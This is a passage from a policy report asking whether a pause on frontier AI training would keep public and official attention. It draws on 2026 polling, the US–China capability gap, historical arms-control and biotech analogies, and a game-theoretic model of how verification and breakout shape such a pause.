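Much less is known about officials. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterm elections. Six per cent included AI and data centres, while 93 per cent included inflation and the cost of living. This suggests that few of them expected to face pressure over AI at the polls, though it doesn't measure how much the staff themselves think about it.

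### What has moved attention

The best numbers for 2023 come from news coverage. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) studied 5,846 articles that the most visited free English-language news sites published in the six months before and the six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Media attention to AI rose tenfold after the launch, from an already historically high level, and articles linked AI more closely to dangers and risks. The six months after the launch also included the release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and the open letter of 22 March, so the whole increase can't be attributed to ChatGPT. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish media, reviews other research that found a similar pattern in coverage of generative AI, with spikes around major breakthroughs and policy debates.

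During a pause, policy debates would continue but most breakthroughs would stop. This is probably the biggest problem for the idea that a growing overhang would hold people's attention. Journalists and the public have responded to models they could use, and a pause is meant to stop developers from making more capable ones.

ChatGPT itself makes the problem a little less severe. OpenAI built it by doing some further training on a model that had finished its main training in early 2022. Much of the capability was therefore months old when the public discovered it, and the main change was that anyone could now talk to the model in a browser. A company could launch something equally striking during a pause if the rules allowed further training of existing models. The launch would get a lot of attention, but the news would be about the product.

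The evidence on jobs and data centres is about attitudes more than salience. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that the share of people who call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 70 per cent in 2026. More people in this group than in earlier years think AI does more harm than good, and more expect it to reduce the number of jobs. Attitudes also differ by party. Pew found that 54 per cent of people who support Democratic candidates consider AI very important to their vote, compared with 34 per cent of those who support Republicans. It also found that 75 per cent of the Democratic group dislike leaders who back local data centres, compared with 44 per cent of the Republican group. Both groups see the same AI progress, so something else must explain these differences.

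None of these polls tests whether abstract progress alone, such as a fall in the compute needed to train a given model, affects attention. The effects of incidents are also hard to separate from those of other events in the same month. Gallup's technology category stayed at 1 per cent in August and September 2026, when AI companies were slowing some of their own work, so any alarm those events caused didn't displace the public's usual concerns.

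### After the 2023 letter

The months after the open letter show that a call for a pause can draw attention to AI risk even when companies carry on training. A week later, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in Time magazine for shutting down AI development. In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google to warn about its dangers. At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk of extinction, which many leading researchers signed.

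Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that by September the letter's organisers had failed to win a pause but might be winning a longer battle. The debate had deepened public unease, voters repeatedly told pollsters they were concerned, and voicing deep fears about AI had become more normal. Techdirt's *2023* gives a more hostile account, in which news outlets competed for the most alarming headline. By June, Time had a cover about the end of humanity.

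In both accounts, attention stayed high for some months, but this is weak evidence for what would happen under a real pause. Companies were still releasing models, which gave people something to refer to in each new warning. The demand for a pause was also unmet, so its supporters had a reason to keep campaigning and journalists had a dispute to cover. If governments had agreed to the six months, many of the people who signed the letter would have got what they wanted. The letter may have lastingly changed what people felt able to say about AI, but the 2026 polls show that such a change can easily coexist with low salience.

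### The product overhang

Irving isn't very worried that a pause would stop economic growth, because he believes there is a massive "product overhang", meaning that people have learned to use only part of what existing models can do. He told Reed that if companies stopped training new models, there would still be an enormous wave of growth as businesses found out where the current ones work well and where they fail. He thinks people would still be getting more out of today's models after ten years.

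Reed asked why, if so, growth statistics didn't already show the benefits, and what Irving would measure instead. Irving didn't offer a measure, but he mentioned how widely people use AI for coding, how impressive models already are at other kinds of analysis, and his own experience of getting better with practice. He also accepted that stronger models would do more things better and probably more cheaply, so a pause would mean giving up some benefits. His answer makes it likely that adoption is far from complete, but the ten-year figure is a guess.

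A product overhang would shrink during a pause as people learned to use the models they already had, while the overhang in compute and algorithms would grow and almost nobody would see it. In the third year, a voter might notice that AI had spread to her doctor's surgery and her children's school, and conclude that the pause wasn't working. Or she might conclude that AI was an ordinary technology and wonder why governments had been so afraid of it.

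Continued deployment would therefore probably keep AI in the news, but it would draw attention to jobs, schools, fraud and electricity bills. It is difficult to separate these from longer-term concerns in Harbath's 81 per cent figure, because her question combines regulation with job protection and somebody who cares only about jobs would agree with it. Present harms can be a good reason to regulate AI, but they do not give a government a reason to fund research into controlling a model that nobody has trained, or to be careful about how a pause ends.

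### Is public attention worth having?

Anton Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that more public attention, which this report has so far treated as good, is not good for much of AI policy. Once the public cares a lot about some aspect of AI, he says, policy on it becomes volatile and detached from the merits. AI is complicated and its effects are hard to trace, so simple stories spread whether or not they are correct. People worried about AI taking jobs, for instance, will blame it for unemployment that has other causes.

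Leicht thinks the strength of feeling against AI will depend on whether politicians find AI useful for making a point they already wanted to make, and on how voters feel about the underlying complaint, such as the state of the economy. In his view, neither is closely tied to how dangerous AI is. His example is a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. He believes that people concerned about AI safety helped to interest them in the subject, but that AI mainly suited their existing case against large corporations. He thinks the resulting bill was badly designed and had almost no chance of passing.

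He also doubts that the public would notice the risks he considers most pressing. These risks, which include the use of AI in cyber or biological attacks and unpredictable behaviour by advanced models, may give little warning. Many critics of AI think it is a scam, which makes it hard for them to believe that it could become too powerful.

Leicht therefore wants to keep policies that require precision, such as international treaties and regulation of the most advanced models, away from public attention for as long as possible. He thinks a popular movement for a pause is doomed to fail, and he expects more from quiet, high-level talks. He makes an exception for policies that can't pass without public pressure, such as large-scale redistribution, and says that public attention also works well for blocking policies. When some politicians tried to impose a moratorium on AI regulation, a coalition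 of people with very little in common defeated it, but they now disagree about what laws they want.

Leicht admits that the obvious democratic objection bothers him. He answers that elected representatives should first have a chance to work out a solution, which voters can then judge. Supporters of regulation also object that companies won't compromise unless the public frightens them. Leicht replies that the prospect of a backlash should be enough, because companies that refuse a reasonable deal now are likely to get much worse regulation later.

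Leicht's argument rests on examples from American politics and his own judgement, though the party gap in Pew's numbers fits it well. He says a loose coalition can prevent things, which is most of what keeping a ban in place requires. But revising a compute cap or planning a gradual exit takes precision, which he thinks is lost when an issue becomes salient. His quiet compromise also depends on companies making concessions because they expect public anger to grow. If people relaxed once a pause began, companies would have less reason to concede just as governments were working out the details.

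The argument that a first pause would make a second one easier relies less on steady attention, because governments would already have the machinery for a pause and some practice in using it. The public wouldn't have to stay interested for years, but it would have to remember the first pause and, as sceptics point out, think it was effective and fair.

Covid-19 lockdowns disrupted everyone's daily life, whereas a halt to training would directly affect very few people, so the comparison counts less against a pause than it might seem to. A pause should cause less backlash, but also leave people with less to remember. A second pause would probably involve more capable AI, so the public might take it more seriously whatever it thought of the first. The agencies set up for a pause, at least, would probably last, if Downs was right that agencies usually outlive the alarm that led to their creation.

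### Two technologies under restraint

If AI is an exception because its inputs keep improving, attention to other restrained technologies should depend on whether they improve too. Antarctic mining and heritable genome editing allow a rough comparison. Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm so that children inherit the change.

In 1988 the states that manage Antarctica under the Antarctic Treaty agreed on a convention that would have permitted regulated mining. The next year a ship spilled fuel off the Antarctic Peninsula, and two months later the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. Environmental groups campaigned hard against the convention, and Australia and France turned against it. In 1991 the treaty states signed a protocol that bans all mineral activity except scientific research. It came into force in 1998 and has no expiry date, but from 2048 any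 state with voting rights under the treaty can ask for a conference to review it.

Nobody was mining in Antarctica when the ban began, and the ice, distance and weather still make mining there unattractive. The ban held even though the subject largely dropped out of public debate. Antarctic mining returned to the news in 2024, when British members of parliament heard evidence about Russian surveys for oil and gas in the Weddell Sea. Russia said the surveys were scientific. Interest revived because of suspicion of another state, without any advance in drilling.

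Antarctica fits the prediction that attention fades when a technology stops advancing. It also shows that a ban can last without much attention if nobody has much to gain by breaking it, but an AI pause would give some actors a strong reason to break it.

Genome editing is a better test because the tools improved greatly. In 2012 researchers described how to use CRISPR, a molecular system from bacteria, to cut DNA at a chosen place. By 2015 a Chinese team had tried it on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. That December, scientists meeting in Washington agreed that using heritable editing in patients would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society. Many countries already had laws against heritable editing. At this stage better tools did draw attention, at least among specialists.

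In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. The World Health Organization set up an expert committee, and in 2019 a group of prominent scientists called for a global moratorium. A Chinese court sent He to prison for three years, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. His experiment used the ordinary form of CRISPR, then about six years old. In October 2019 other researchers published prime editing, a more precise method that can make many changes ordinary CRISPR is poorly suited to, but no comparable round of government action followed.

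The timing of official responses is a cruder measure than a poll, but it suggests fairly clearly that the announcement prompted them. Specialists had been alerted by progress in the tools, but it took a breach of the norm to alert everyone else. This may be partly because the tools improved mainly through research that remained legal, on treatments whose changes patients don't pass on to their children. When regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment in late 2023, for inherited blood disorders, the public learned about gene editing as medicine. An AI pause that allowed companies to keep improving their products could have a similar effect.

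A breach might also alert people to an AI overhang. But He Jiankui publicised the births of the gene-edited babies himself, while a developer that had secretly trained a forbidden model would have good reason to say nothing until it was ready to use it.

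## Would suspicion of a rival's secret work keep governments alert?

Knowing that a rival could train AI in secret might be enough to keep governments watching. A government that can't confirm a rival's restraint still has to make plans, and defence planners tend to prepare for the worst case they find believable. Suppose officials think there is a one in ten chance that a rival is training in secret, and that success would give it a lasting military advantage. Their suspicion would probably be wrong, but the possible loss is so large that they would keep paying people to look. Finding nothing for a year wouldn't reassure them much, because a well-hidden project would leave little for them to find.

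Suspicion could therefore keep governments attentive without a new product, an accident or worried voters. It requires only officials whose job is to suspect rivals, and intelligence services already employ many of them.

If the US paused alone, its officials could measure the gap closing with each new Chinese model, and they would fear falling behind. Under a treaty, they would have no new models to compare and would fear that a rival was working in secret. A fair amount of evidence from 2026 bears on the first situation, while the best evidence on the second comes from older arms treaties.

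### How far behind is China?

Most estimates put the best Chinese models several months behind the best American ones. An analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, puts the gap at six to seven months. It relies mainly on Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts the gap at three to six months. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, put it at six to nine months and said "every month counts".

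Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's author would add about two months to the American lead for this reason. Chinese commentators prefer to cite Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which reported that the best American models performed only 2.7 per cent better overall than the best Chinese ones. A small difference in test scores can still take months of work to close, so this figure does not necessarily mean the two countries are near parity.

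The gap may also be growing. Tom's Hardware reported in late November that it could reach nine months, because the US had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American companies had made their models harder to copy (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China gets nearly a quarter of its AI compute through remote access and another fifth from smuggled chips, according to Mint (*America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*).

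For a pause, the size of the gap matters less than how much of China's progress depends on American progress. A follower gains from the leader's published, copied or leaked advances, a process called diffusion. One important channel is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

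IFP estimates that the top US developers have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese competitors, which should put them about 13 months ahead, judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. It estimates that distillation closes about six and a half months of that gap, though it had little evidence to calibrate this. ChinaTalk concludes that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans. Its author suspects that diffusion as a whole saves more time than IFP's estimate for distillation alone, because followers can also buy training data after the price has fallen and hear about techniques that others have already tested.

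### Could the US afford to slow down?

If much of China's progress comes from following the US, an American slowdown would slow China too. ChinaTalk applies this argument to two policies, one restricting developers' compute or their use of AI to automate AI research, for example, and the other requiring them to test new models for longer before release. If distillation saves Chinese developers about six months, and American companies hold back their models for six extra months, the Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from. The balance between the two countries might hardly change.

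Limits on compute would also reduce the American lead less than they seem to, because each doubling of compute adds about the same amount of capability. If a sixteenfold advantage, or four doublings, gives a 13-month lead, each doubling gives a little over three months. By this measure, American developers that gave up half their compute would lose about three months of their lead, and perhaps less, since their competitors would have less to copy. ChinaTalk's author expects such limits to remove a good part of the lead but probably not all of it. Release delays would probably preserve it, though the author points out that they don't slow the growth of capabilities inside companies.

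In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the US has nine times as much AI compute as China. This figure compares whole countries, whereas IFP's factor of 16 compares leading developers. He thinks the compute advantage amounts to a lead of years and matters more than being a few months ahead in research.

A leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable models, close to what the square-root rule in Gan's model gives. The American developer could therefore match its competitor's speed with less than a third of its compute and use the rest for safety and security. Even if Chinese models became as good as American ones, the US could run about nine times as many models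 as China.

He also doubts that working at full speed produces the fastest progress. By the time he wrote, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had set OpenAI back weeks to months. He argues that the American lead means little while a foreign state could steal the models, so time spent protecting them might preserve more of the lead than it uses up.

Parrack calls his analysis preliminary and assumes that slowing down is a good idea on safety grounds. He considers three ways the argument could fail: China might pool its compute when the US couldn't, export controls might break down, or the US might lose its lead by accident. The first looks especially important, because competing companies hold the American compute and the government can't simply combine it.

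Neither analysis shows that the US could safely pause completely. Parrack discusses research that continues below its maximum speed, and the milder of ChinaTalk's policies doesn't slow research at all. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the US halted completely. It thinks the US could reduce the risks substantially in that time and speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. Officials would have good reason to stay alert during that year, but they would mostly be watching for when to resume.

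### How large a lead would feel safe?

These estimates would be more useful if officials had a particular lead in mind. Several people in Washington told Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, that stricter export controls would make the US more comfortable with slowing down. But when she asked people there how far ahead the US would have to be, nobody seemed to have a clear answer. She infers from American policy that the working answer is "the larger, the better".

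Qian argues that how safe the US feels depends more on perceived threat than on benchmarks. People who accept that Chinese models are behind often point instead to China's talent, electricity, data or commercial success, the popularity of its open models, or how fast its firms adopt AI. She thinks most of these strengths have little to do with who has the most capable models. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't make up for a shortage of advanced chips. She expects people to keep using "get ahead first" as an argument against regulation if the anxiety remains, however far ahead the US gets.

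Her evidence is mostly conversations and her own reading of the policy debate, but statements from the industry fit it. Dario Amodei has written that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" so they have room to slow down. His company, Anthropic, wants democracies to establish a "commanding lead" by 2028, but neither phrase specifies how large a lead would be enough.

Some evidence points the other way. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve talks with China. So a lead can make a government more relaxed. But Chan was talking about willingness to hold talks, which is a much smaller concession than giving up part of the lead.

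Some companies also have a reason to encourage suspicion. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes nearly a decade of warnings about China from technology companies that wanted government contracts or lighter regulation. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started a huge project, similar to a secret weapons programme, to build human-level AI, and asked for billions in public funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The Pentagon's budget request for AI more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, to $1.8 billion. Transformer's account is openly critical of the industry, and some of the people it quotes may have sincerely believed their warnings. But it shows that fear of a rival can sustain funding for years on thin evidence, and that much of the money goes towards speeding up AI development.

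During a pause, companies that wanted to resume could make similar claims about secret foreign work, and people outside the intelligence services would find those claims harder to check.

### What Washington and Beijing made of the slowdown calls

In September 2026, American officials and Chinese commentators both responded to proposals for a slowdown by talking about the rival country. After Amodei called on the industry to slow down and Altman and Elon Musk voiced support, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the US couldn't have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI companies should answer for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

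*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) collected Chinese reactions for the Global Times, a state newspaper. The commentators saw little difference between the American positions. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that leading companies want everyone else to slow down while they keep running. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a cover for companies whose huge investments hadn't given them an overwhelming advantage. A Foreign Ministry spokesman was more careful and criticised fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition".

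A state newspaper chooses its experts, so this may not be what Chinese officials think in private. But the experts' reading has some basis, because Amodei's essay also called for tighter limits on chip exports to China and for action against distillation. An American who worries about losing control of AI can consistently support both a slowdown and export controls, but from Beijing the combination looks like an attempt to hold China back.

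This is a problem for the idea that mutual suspicion would make governments careful. Officials on both sides were paying attention to AI and to each other, but their suspicion discouraged restraint before anyone had agreed to any. Washington took it as a reason not to stop, and it led the Chinese press to doubt that the Americans would.

### What the US–China dialogue has produced

The two governments have nevertheless started to talk. After the leaders met in Beijing in May, China's Foreign Ministry said they had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led a first exchange in September during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

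Later that month, at their summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping formally announced the dialogue, along with a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese text uses "AI".

The channel is meant for emergencies, such as an AI agent from one country breaking into important systems in the other. The governments would then need a way to explain that it wasn't a deliberate attack. The Straits Times reported before the leaders' next meeting that it was still unclear what would count as an incident or who would be at each end of the line. Chan told the paper that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

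Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

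The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that officials would hold the next round of the US-China AI dialogue on 27 November. It isn't clear whether they did. The Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, had expected that round to cover how to classify risks, which incidents each side must report and how quickly, and how to involve other countries.

So far the dialogue has produced one exchange, a channel with undefined rules, and a spoken understanding about military decisions. It hasn't limited training or given either country a way to check what the other is doing. Three summits in seven months suggest that rivalry can keep AI on the leaders' agenda. But the leaders were also negotiating over tariffs, and AI companies were releasing powerful new models throughout, so the meetings are weak evidence of how much attention a quiet pause would get.

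### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Biological weapons are a closer test of secret work under a mutual ban. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, banned states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and then greatly expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. At its peak, the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people.

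The technology behind biological weapons was still advancing as the ban on them took shape. Researchers learned to combine DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, and each superpower had reason to suspect the other. If improving inputs and suspicion keep governments alert, there should be signs of it in this case.

American analysts became suspicious early. By the mid-1970s, satellites had photographed construction at Soviet sites that some of them linked to biological weapons, and an American newspaper reported this in 1975. But the convention did not provide for inspections, and although a state could complain to the UN Security Council, the Soviet Union had a veto there. Specialists remained suspicious, but their suspicion led to little action.

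In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Reports reached the West over the following months. The US government asked Moscow for an explanation in March 1980, during the convention's first review conference. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

Many American officials didn't believe the meat explanation, but some respected scientists thought it was plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government. Soviet doctors presented it to audiences in the US as late as 1988. Although the accident was visible and deadly, the dispute over its cause lasted more than a decade and ended only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak, and a team led by Meselson later showed that most of the victims had been in a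 narrow strip downwind of the facility.

In 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and revealed how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was. Western governments had suspected it existed for about 15 years but had badly underestimated its size.

Suspicion led to sustained spending on biological defence only to some extent. The US Army's research in the field had shrunk after 1969 and grew several-fold in the 1980s. That growth followed Sverdlovsk but also coincided with Ronald Reagan's general increase in military spending, so it is hard to say how much was due to suspicion of the Soviet programme. Even so, when the US prepared for war with Iraq in 1990, it was short of anthrax vaccine, and it vaccinated only about 150,000 of the nearly 700,000 troops it sent. Spending rose much more after someone posted anthrax to American journalists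 and politicians in 2001, killing five people. Federal spending on civilian biodefence went from well under $1 billion a year to several billion within about two years.

The Soviet side provides better evidence that suspicion can last. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the US was running a secret programme until he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991. If his account is right, unfounded suspicion helped to hold senior officials' attention for almost 20 years and helped them to justify making the weapons that the treaty banned. Soviet leaders had other motives, including the military promise of genetic engineering, but fear of American cheating gave people inside the programme a reason to think they were only keeping up with the Americans.

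The US had nuclear weapons and didn't need biological ones to deter an attack, so it could tolerate the uncertainty, and it didn't restart its own biological weapons programme. Uncertainty about a rival's AI work might be harder to tolerate. If governments believed that a secret AI project could give a rival a decisive advantage, they would probably spend more on watching for one, but they would also be under more pressure to start their own.

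### What verification does to suspicion

Verification gives each party to an agreement ways to check that the others are keeping it. Its effect on suspicion depends on how often it catches real violations and how often it raises false alarms.

Suppose officials initially think there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival is cheating. Suppose also that a strong monitoring system would catch 90 per cent of secret projects in a year and raise a false alarm in 1 per cent of years with no secret project, while a weak one would catch half and raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of such years. Officials can then use probability theory to work out how suspicious they should be at the end of the year.

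| | Strong system | Weak system |
|---|---|---|
| Before any checks | 10% | 10% |
| After a year with no alarm | About 1% | About 6% |
| After an alarm | About 91% | About 36% |

With the strong system, a year without an alarm removes most of the worry, and an alarm is good reason to act. With the weak system, officials would keep more than half of their original suspicion after a quiet year. An alarm would more than triple that original suspicion, but the rival would still probably be innocent. Further quiet years would reassure officials less than the first, because a project that was missed once might be hidden where the system would keep missing it.

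The 1987 treaty between the US and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range nuclear missiles comes close to the strong case. Inspectors watched the two countries destroy nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991 and continued their visits until 2001. During those years, the two countries had little reason to plan for a hidden force of banned missiles. Suspicion returned after the inspections ended. In 2014 the US publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and in 2019 the US left the treaty.

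The attempt to check Biopreparat was much weaker. American and British inspectors visited some of its sites in January 1991, found equipment that was hard to explain as civilian, and got evasive answers. They left more suspicious than they had arrived, and their suspicions were correct. The Soviet return visit in December persuaded Alibek that the American programme was over, but by his account others in Moscow still wanted the report to say it was running. Russia, Britain and the US agreed in 1992 to extend the visits to military sites, but the process broke down within a few years. The US still accuses Russia of having a biological weapons programme.

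These cases complicate the argument that suspicion would keep a paused AI race urgent. Good verification would remove much of the suspicion, and with it a reason for senior officials to keep thinking about the pause. The inspectors and the analysts who read their reports would still have jobs, so some attention would survive, as Downs would have predicted. Weak verification would keep more people alert, but through repeated scares. Each scare would give some of them an argument for resuming before the other side did, so few people would choose weak verification just to keep attention on the pause.

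Governments might not have this choice if they agreed a treaty soon. The AI Futures Project thinks that auditors inside companies would be enough for an American slowdown, but that an agreement with China would need equipment to verify how chips are being used, much of which still has to be developed. It also worries about compute that no agreement covers. Without preparation, it says, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while to convince the other that it had stopped.

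## Does a growing overhang push the parties to prepare or to resume?

Even if officials stay attentive because they worry about the overhang or about each other, they still have to decide how to respond. Suppose a forbidden model would now take half as much compute to train as it would have last year. That gives an official at a safety agency a reason to speed up alignment research and testing. A developer would see a product that has become cheaper to build, and military planners would see something a rival could build before anyone notices. All of them would feel that time was short, but only the safety official would respond by preparing.

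### What each party gets from waiting

A developer with a lead can use some of that lead to pause and prepare, even if no one else stops. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no enforcement regime and is unlikely to become permanent. A competitor that caught up might agree to stop too if the case for extra precautions were very clear, but Bostrom expects that the pause would still end as more developers reached the same level. The leader knows roughly how long it has, which helps it plan safety work. It also knows it must be ready to train again when the pause ends, so it would probably spend the last months preparing to resume.

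Under a treaty, the gap between leader and follower stays the same, but growing chip stocks shorten the time the follower would need to close it. Military planners in the leading country would then have an argument for ending the pause while the lead was still useful.

During a pause, the follower has nothing new to copy, but the leader can't pull further ahead. The follower will probably be more tempted to cheat later, when its own chips could let it catch up quickly.

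Companies would go on selling access to existing models during a pause. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that developers who were sure an agreement would lapse on a fixed date could use the remaining time to prepare for a bigger development effort. They might stockpile chips and data, for example, which would prepare them only to resume development quickly.

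A pause gives safety researchers time, and perhaps some of the compute that training no longer uses. But Bostrom expects their work to go fastest once a dangerous system exists and they can study it. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, several slower years, and finally very slow fundamental research. If these reasonable guesses are right, a pause well before such a system exists brings only moderate progress, and some researchers will want to resume development to have something better to study. In a long pause after the system exists, the useful discoveries come early while the overhang keeps growing.

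### An agreement that gets harder to keep

Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, from November 2026, is a model of two countries that agree to stop capability research and continue safety research. The follower starts six months behind. Outside the agreement, it advances through its own research, which speeds up as its compute grows and its models improve, and through diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the gap with the leader every month. In symbols,

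F_B′ = a × e^(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × max(F − F_B, 0)

where F_B is the follower's capability, F_B′ its gain per month and F the leader's capability. The speed of the follower's own research at the start is a, and γ is the growth rate of its research capacity. The function φ measures how much models of a given capability speed up research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

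The AI Futures Project estimates that a follower would take about a year to catch a halted leader. To match that estimate, diffusion has to close 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month and supply 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start. Catching up takes about twice as long as the six-month lead suggests because diffusion slows as the gap narrows, so the follower closes the last part of it mostly through its own research.

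During the pause, neither country's capability changes, but compute doubles every six months, somewhat faster than recent chip sales have grown. A secret project that starts later therefore has more chips to use. If the follower starts one when the pause begins, it matches the leader's frozen capability in 12 months. Starting at month 12 shortens this to 8.61 months, and starting at month 24 shortens it to 5.74.

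The leader has to detect the project and restart its own training within that time, which Gan calls the response window. As the window shrinks, monitoring has to work faster. A rule requiring inspectors to find every violation within a year would be adequate at the start. At month 12, inspectors could meet it by finding a project ten months after it began, but the follower would already have overtaken the leader.

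To work out how much monitoring each government would pay for, Gan gives both countries a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country gets 3.2 if it breaks out without a response, and 0.6 if it waits while the other breaks out. Monitoring has to make cheating a poor bet, which requires

m ≥ ξ/w, with ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383

where m is the monthly rate at which monitoring would uncover a secret project and w is the response window in months. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m. A country gains 1.5 from pausing instead of racing, so it won't pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The two limits meet when the window is 6.89 months.

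| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than the pause is worth, and both governments would rather race.

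This monitoring is weak even before month 18.9. At the start, it would catch a secret project within the 12-month window only 32 per cent of the time. Given these payoffs, that is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a breakout would still succeed about two times in three. A government that wanted to stop breakouts reliably would have to pay for much more monitoring.

Other assumptions move the date a long way.

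| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Of the model's results, the one on safety research best supports the hopeful view. If the follower has to match the leader's safety work, cooperation becomes less dangerous. Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent, in line with his simulations. Both countries then gain more from the pause and are less tempted to cheat. The agreement lasts longer than in the original example unless checking the safety work raises monitoring costs by more than 27 per cent.

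The rows about restarting are less reassuring. In this model, the threat of a return to training deters cheating, and each month a government needs to restart shortens the agreement by about four months. A government following this logic would keep chips, staff and plans ready for resumption throughout the pause, and some of those staff would be people it wanted for safety research.

Safety research can also make the threat to resume more credible. When Gan replaces the game's mild risks with those of the scenario behind it, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a rival broke the pause then, the leader would rather keep waiting than resume in response, so its threat is not credible. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race looks survivable enough to make the threat credible, and cooperation can be sustained from then until month 10.4.

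Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring himself and calls the calibration illustrative, so these dates are not forecasts. Racing remains a possible outcome even where cooperation could work in the model. Gan also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is decisive. In his simulation, however, a follower that breaks out at the start overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses top human experts. His dates therefore matter only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

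Gan's model doesn't include the public or changes in attention. But he describes the risks in the game as the stakes that governments perceive, so we can use his formulas to estimate what would happen if perceptions changed, though he doesn't run these cases himself. If officials came to think that a race carried a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 40, the critical window would rise to about 10.3 months, and cooperation would stop being supportable shortly before month 6. At 50 per cent, cooperation would last until about month 28. If officials instead put a quarter more value on the strategic control that a winner would gain, it would end around month 14. The sizes of these changes depend on Gan's assumed numbers, but it makes sense that officials would keep a pause longer if they grew more afraid of the technology and give it up sooner if they grew more interested in winning.

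### A crowd below the limit

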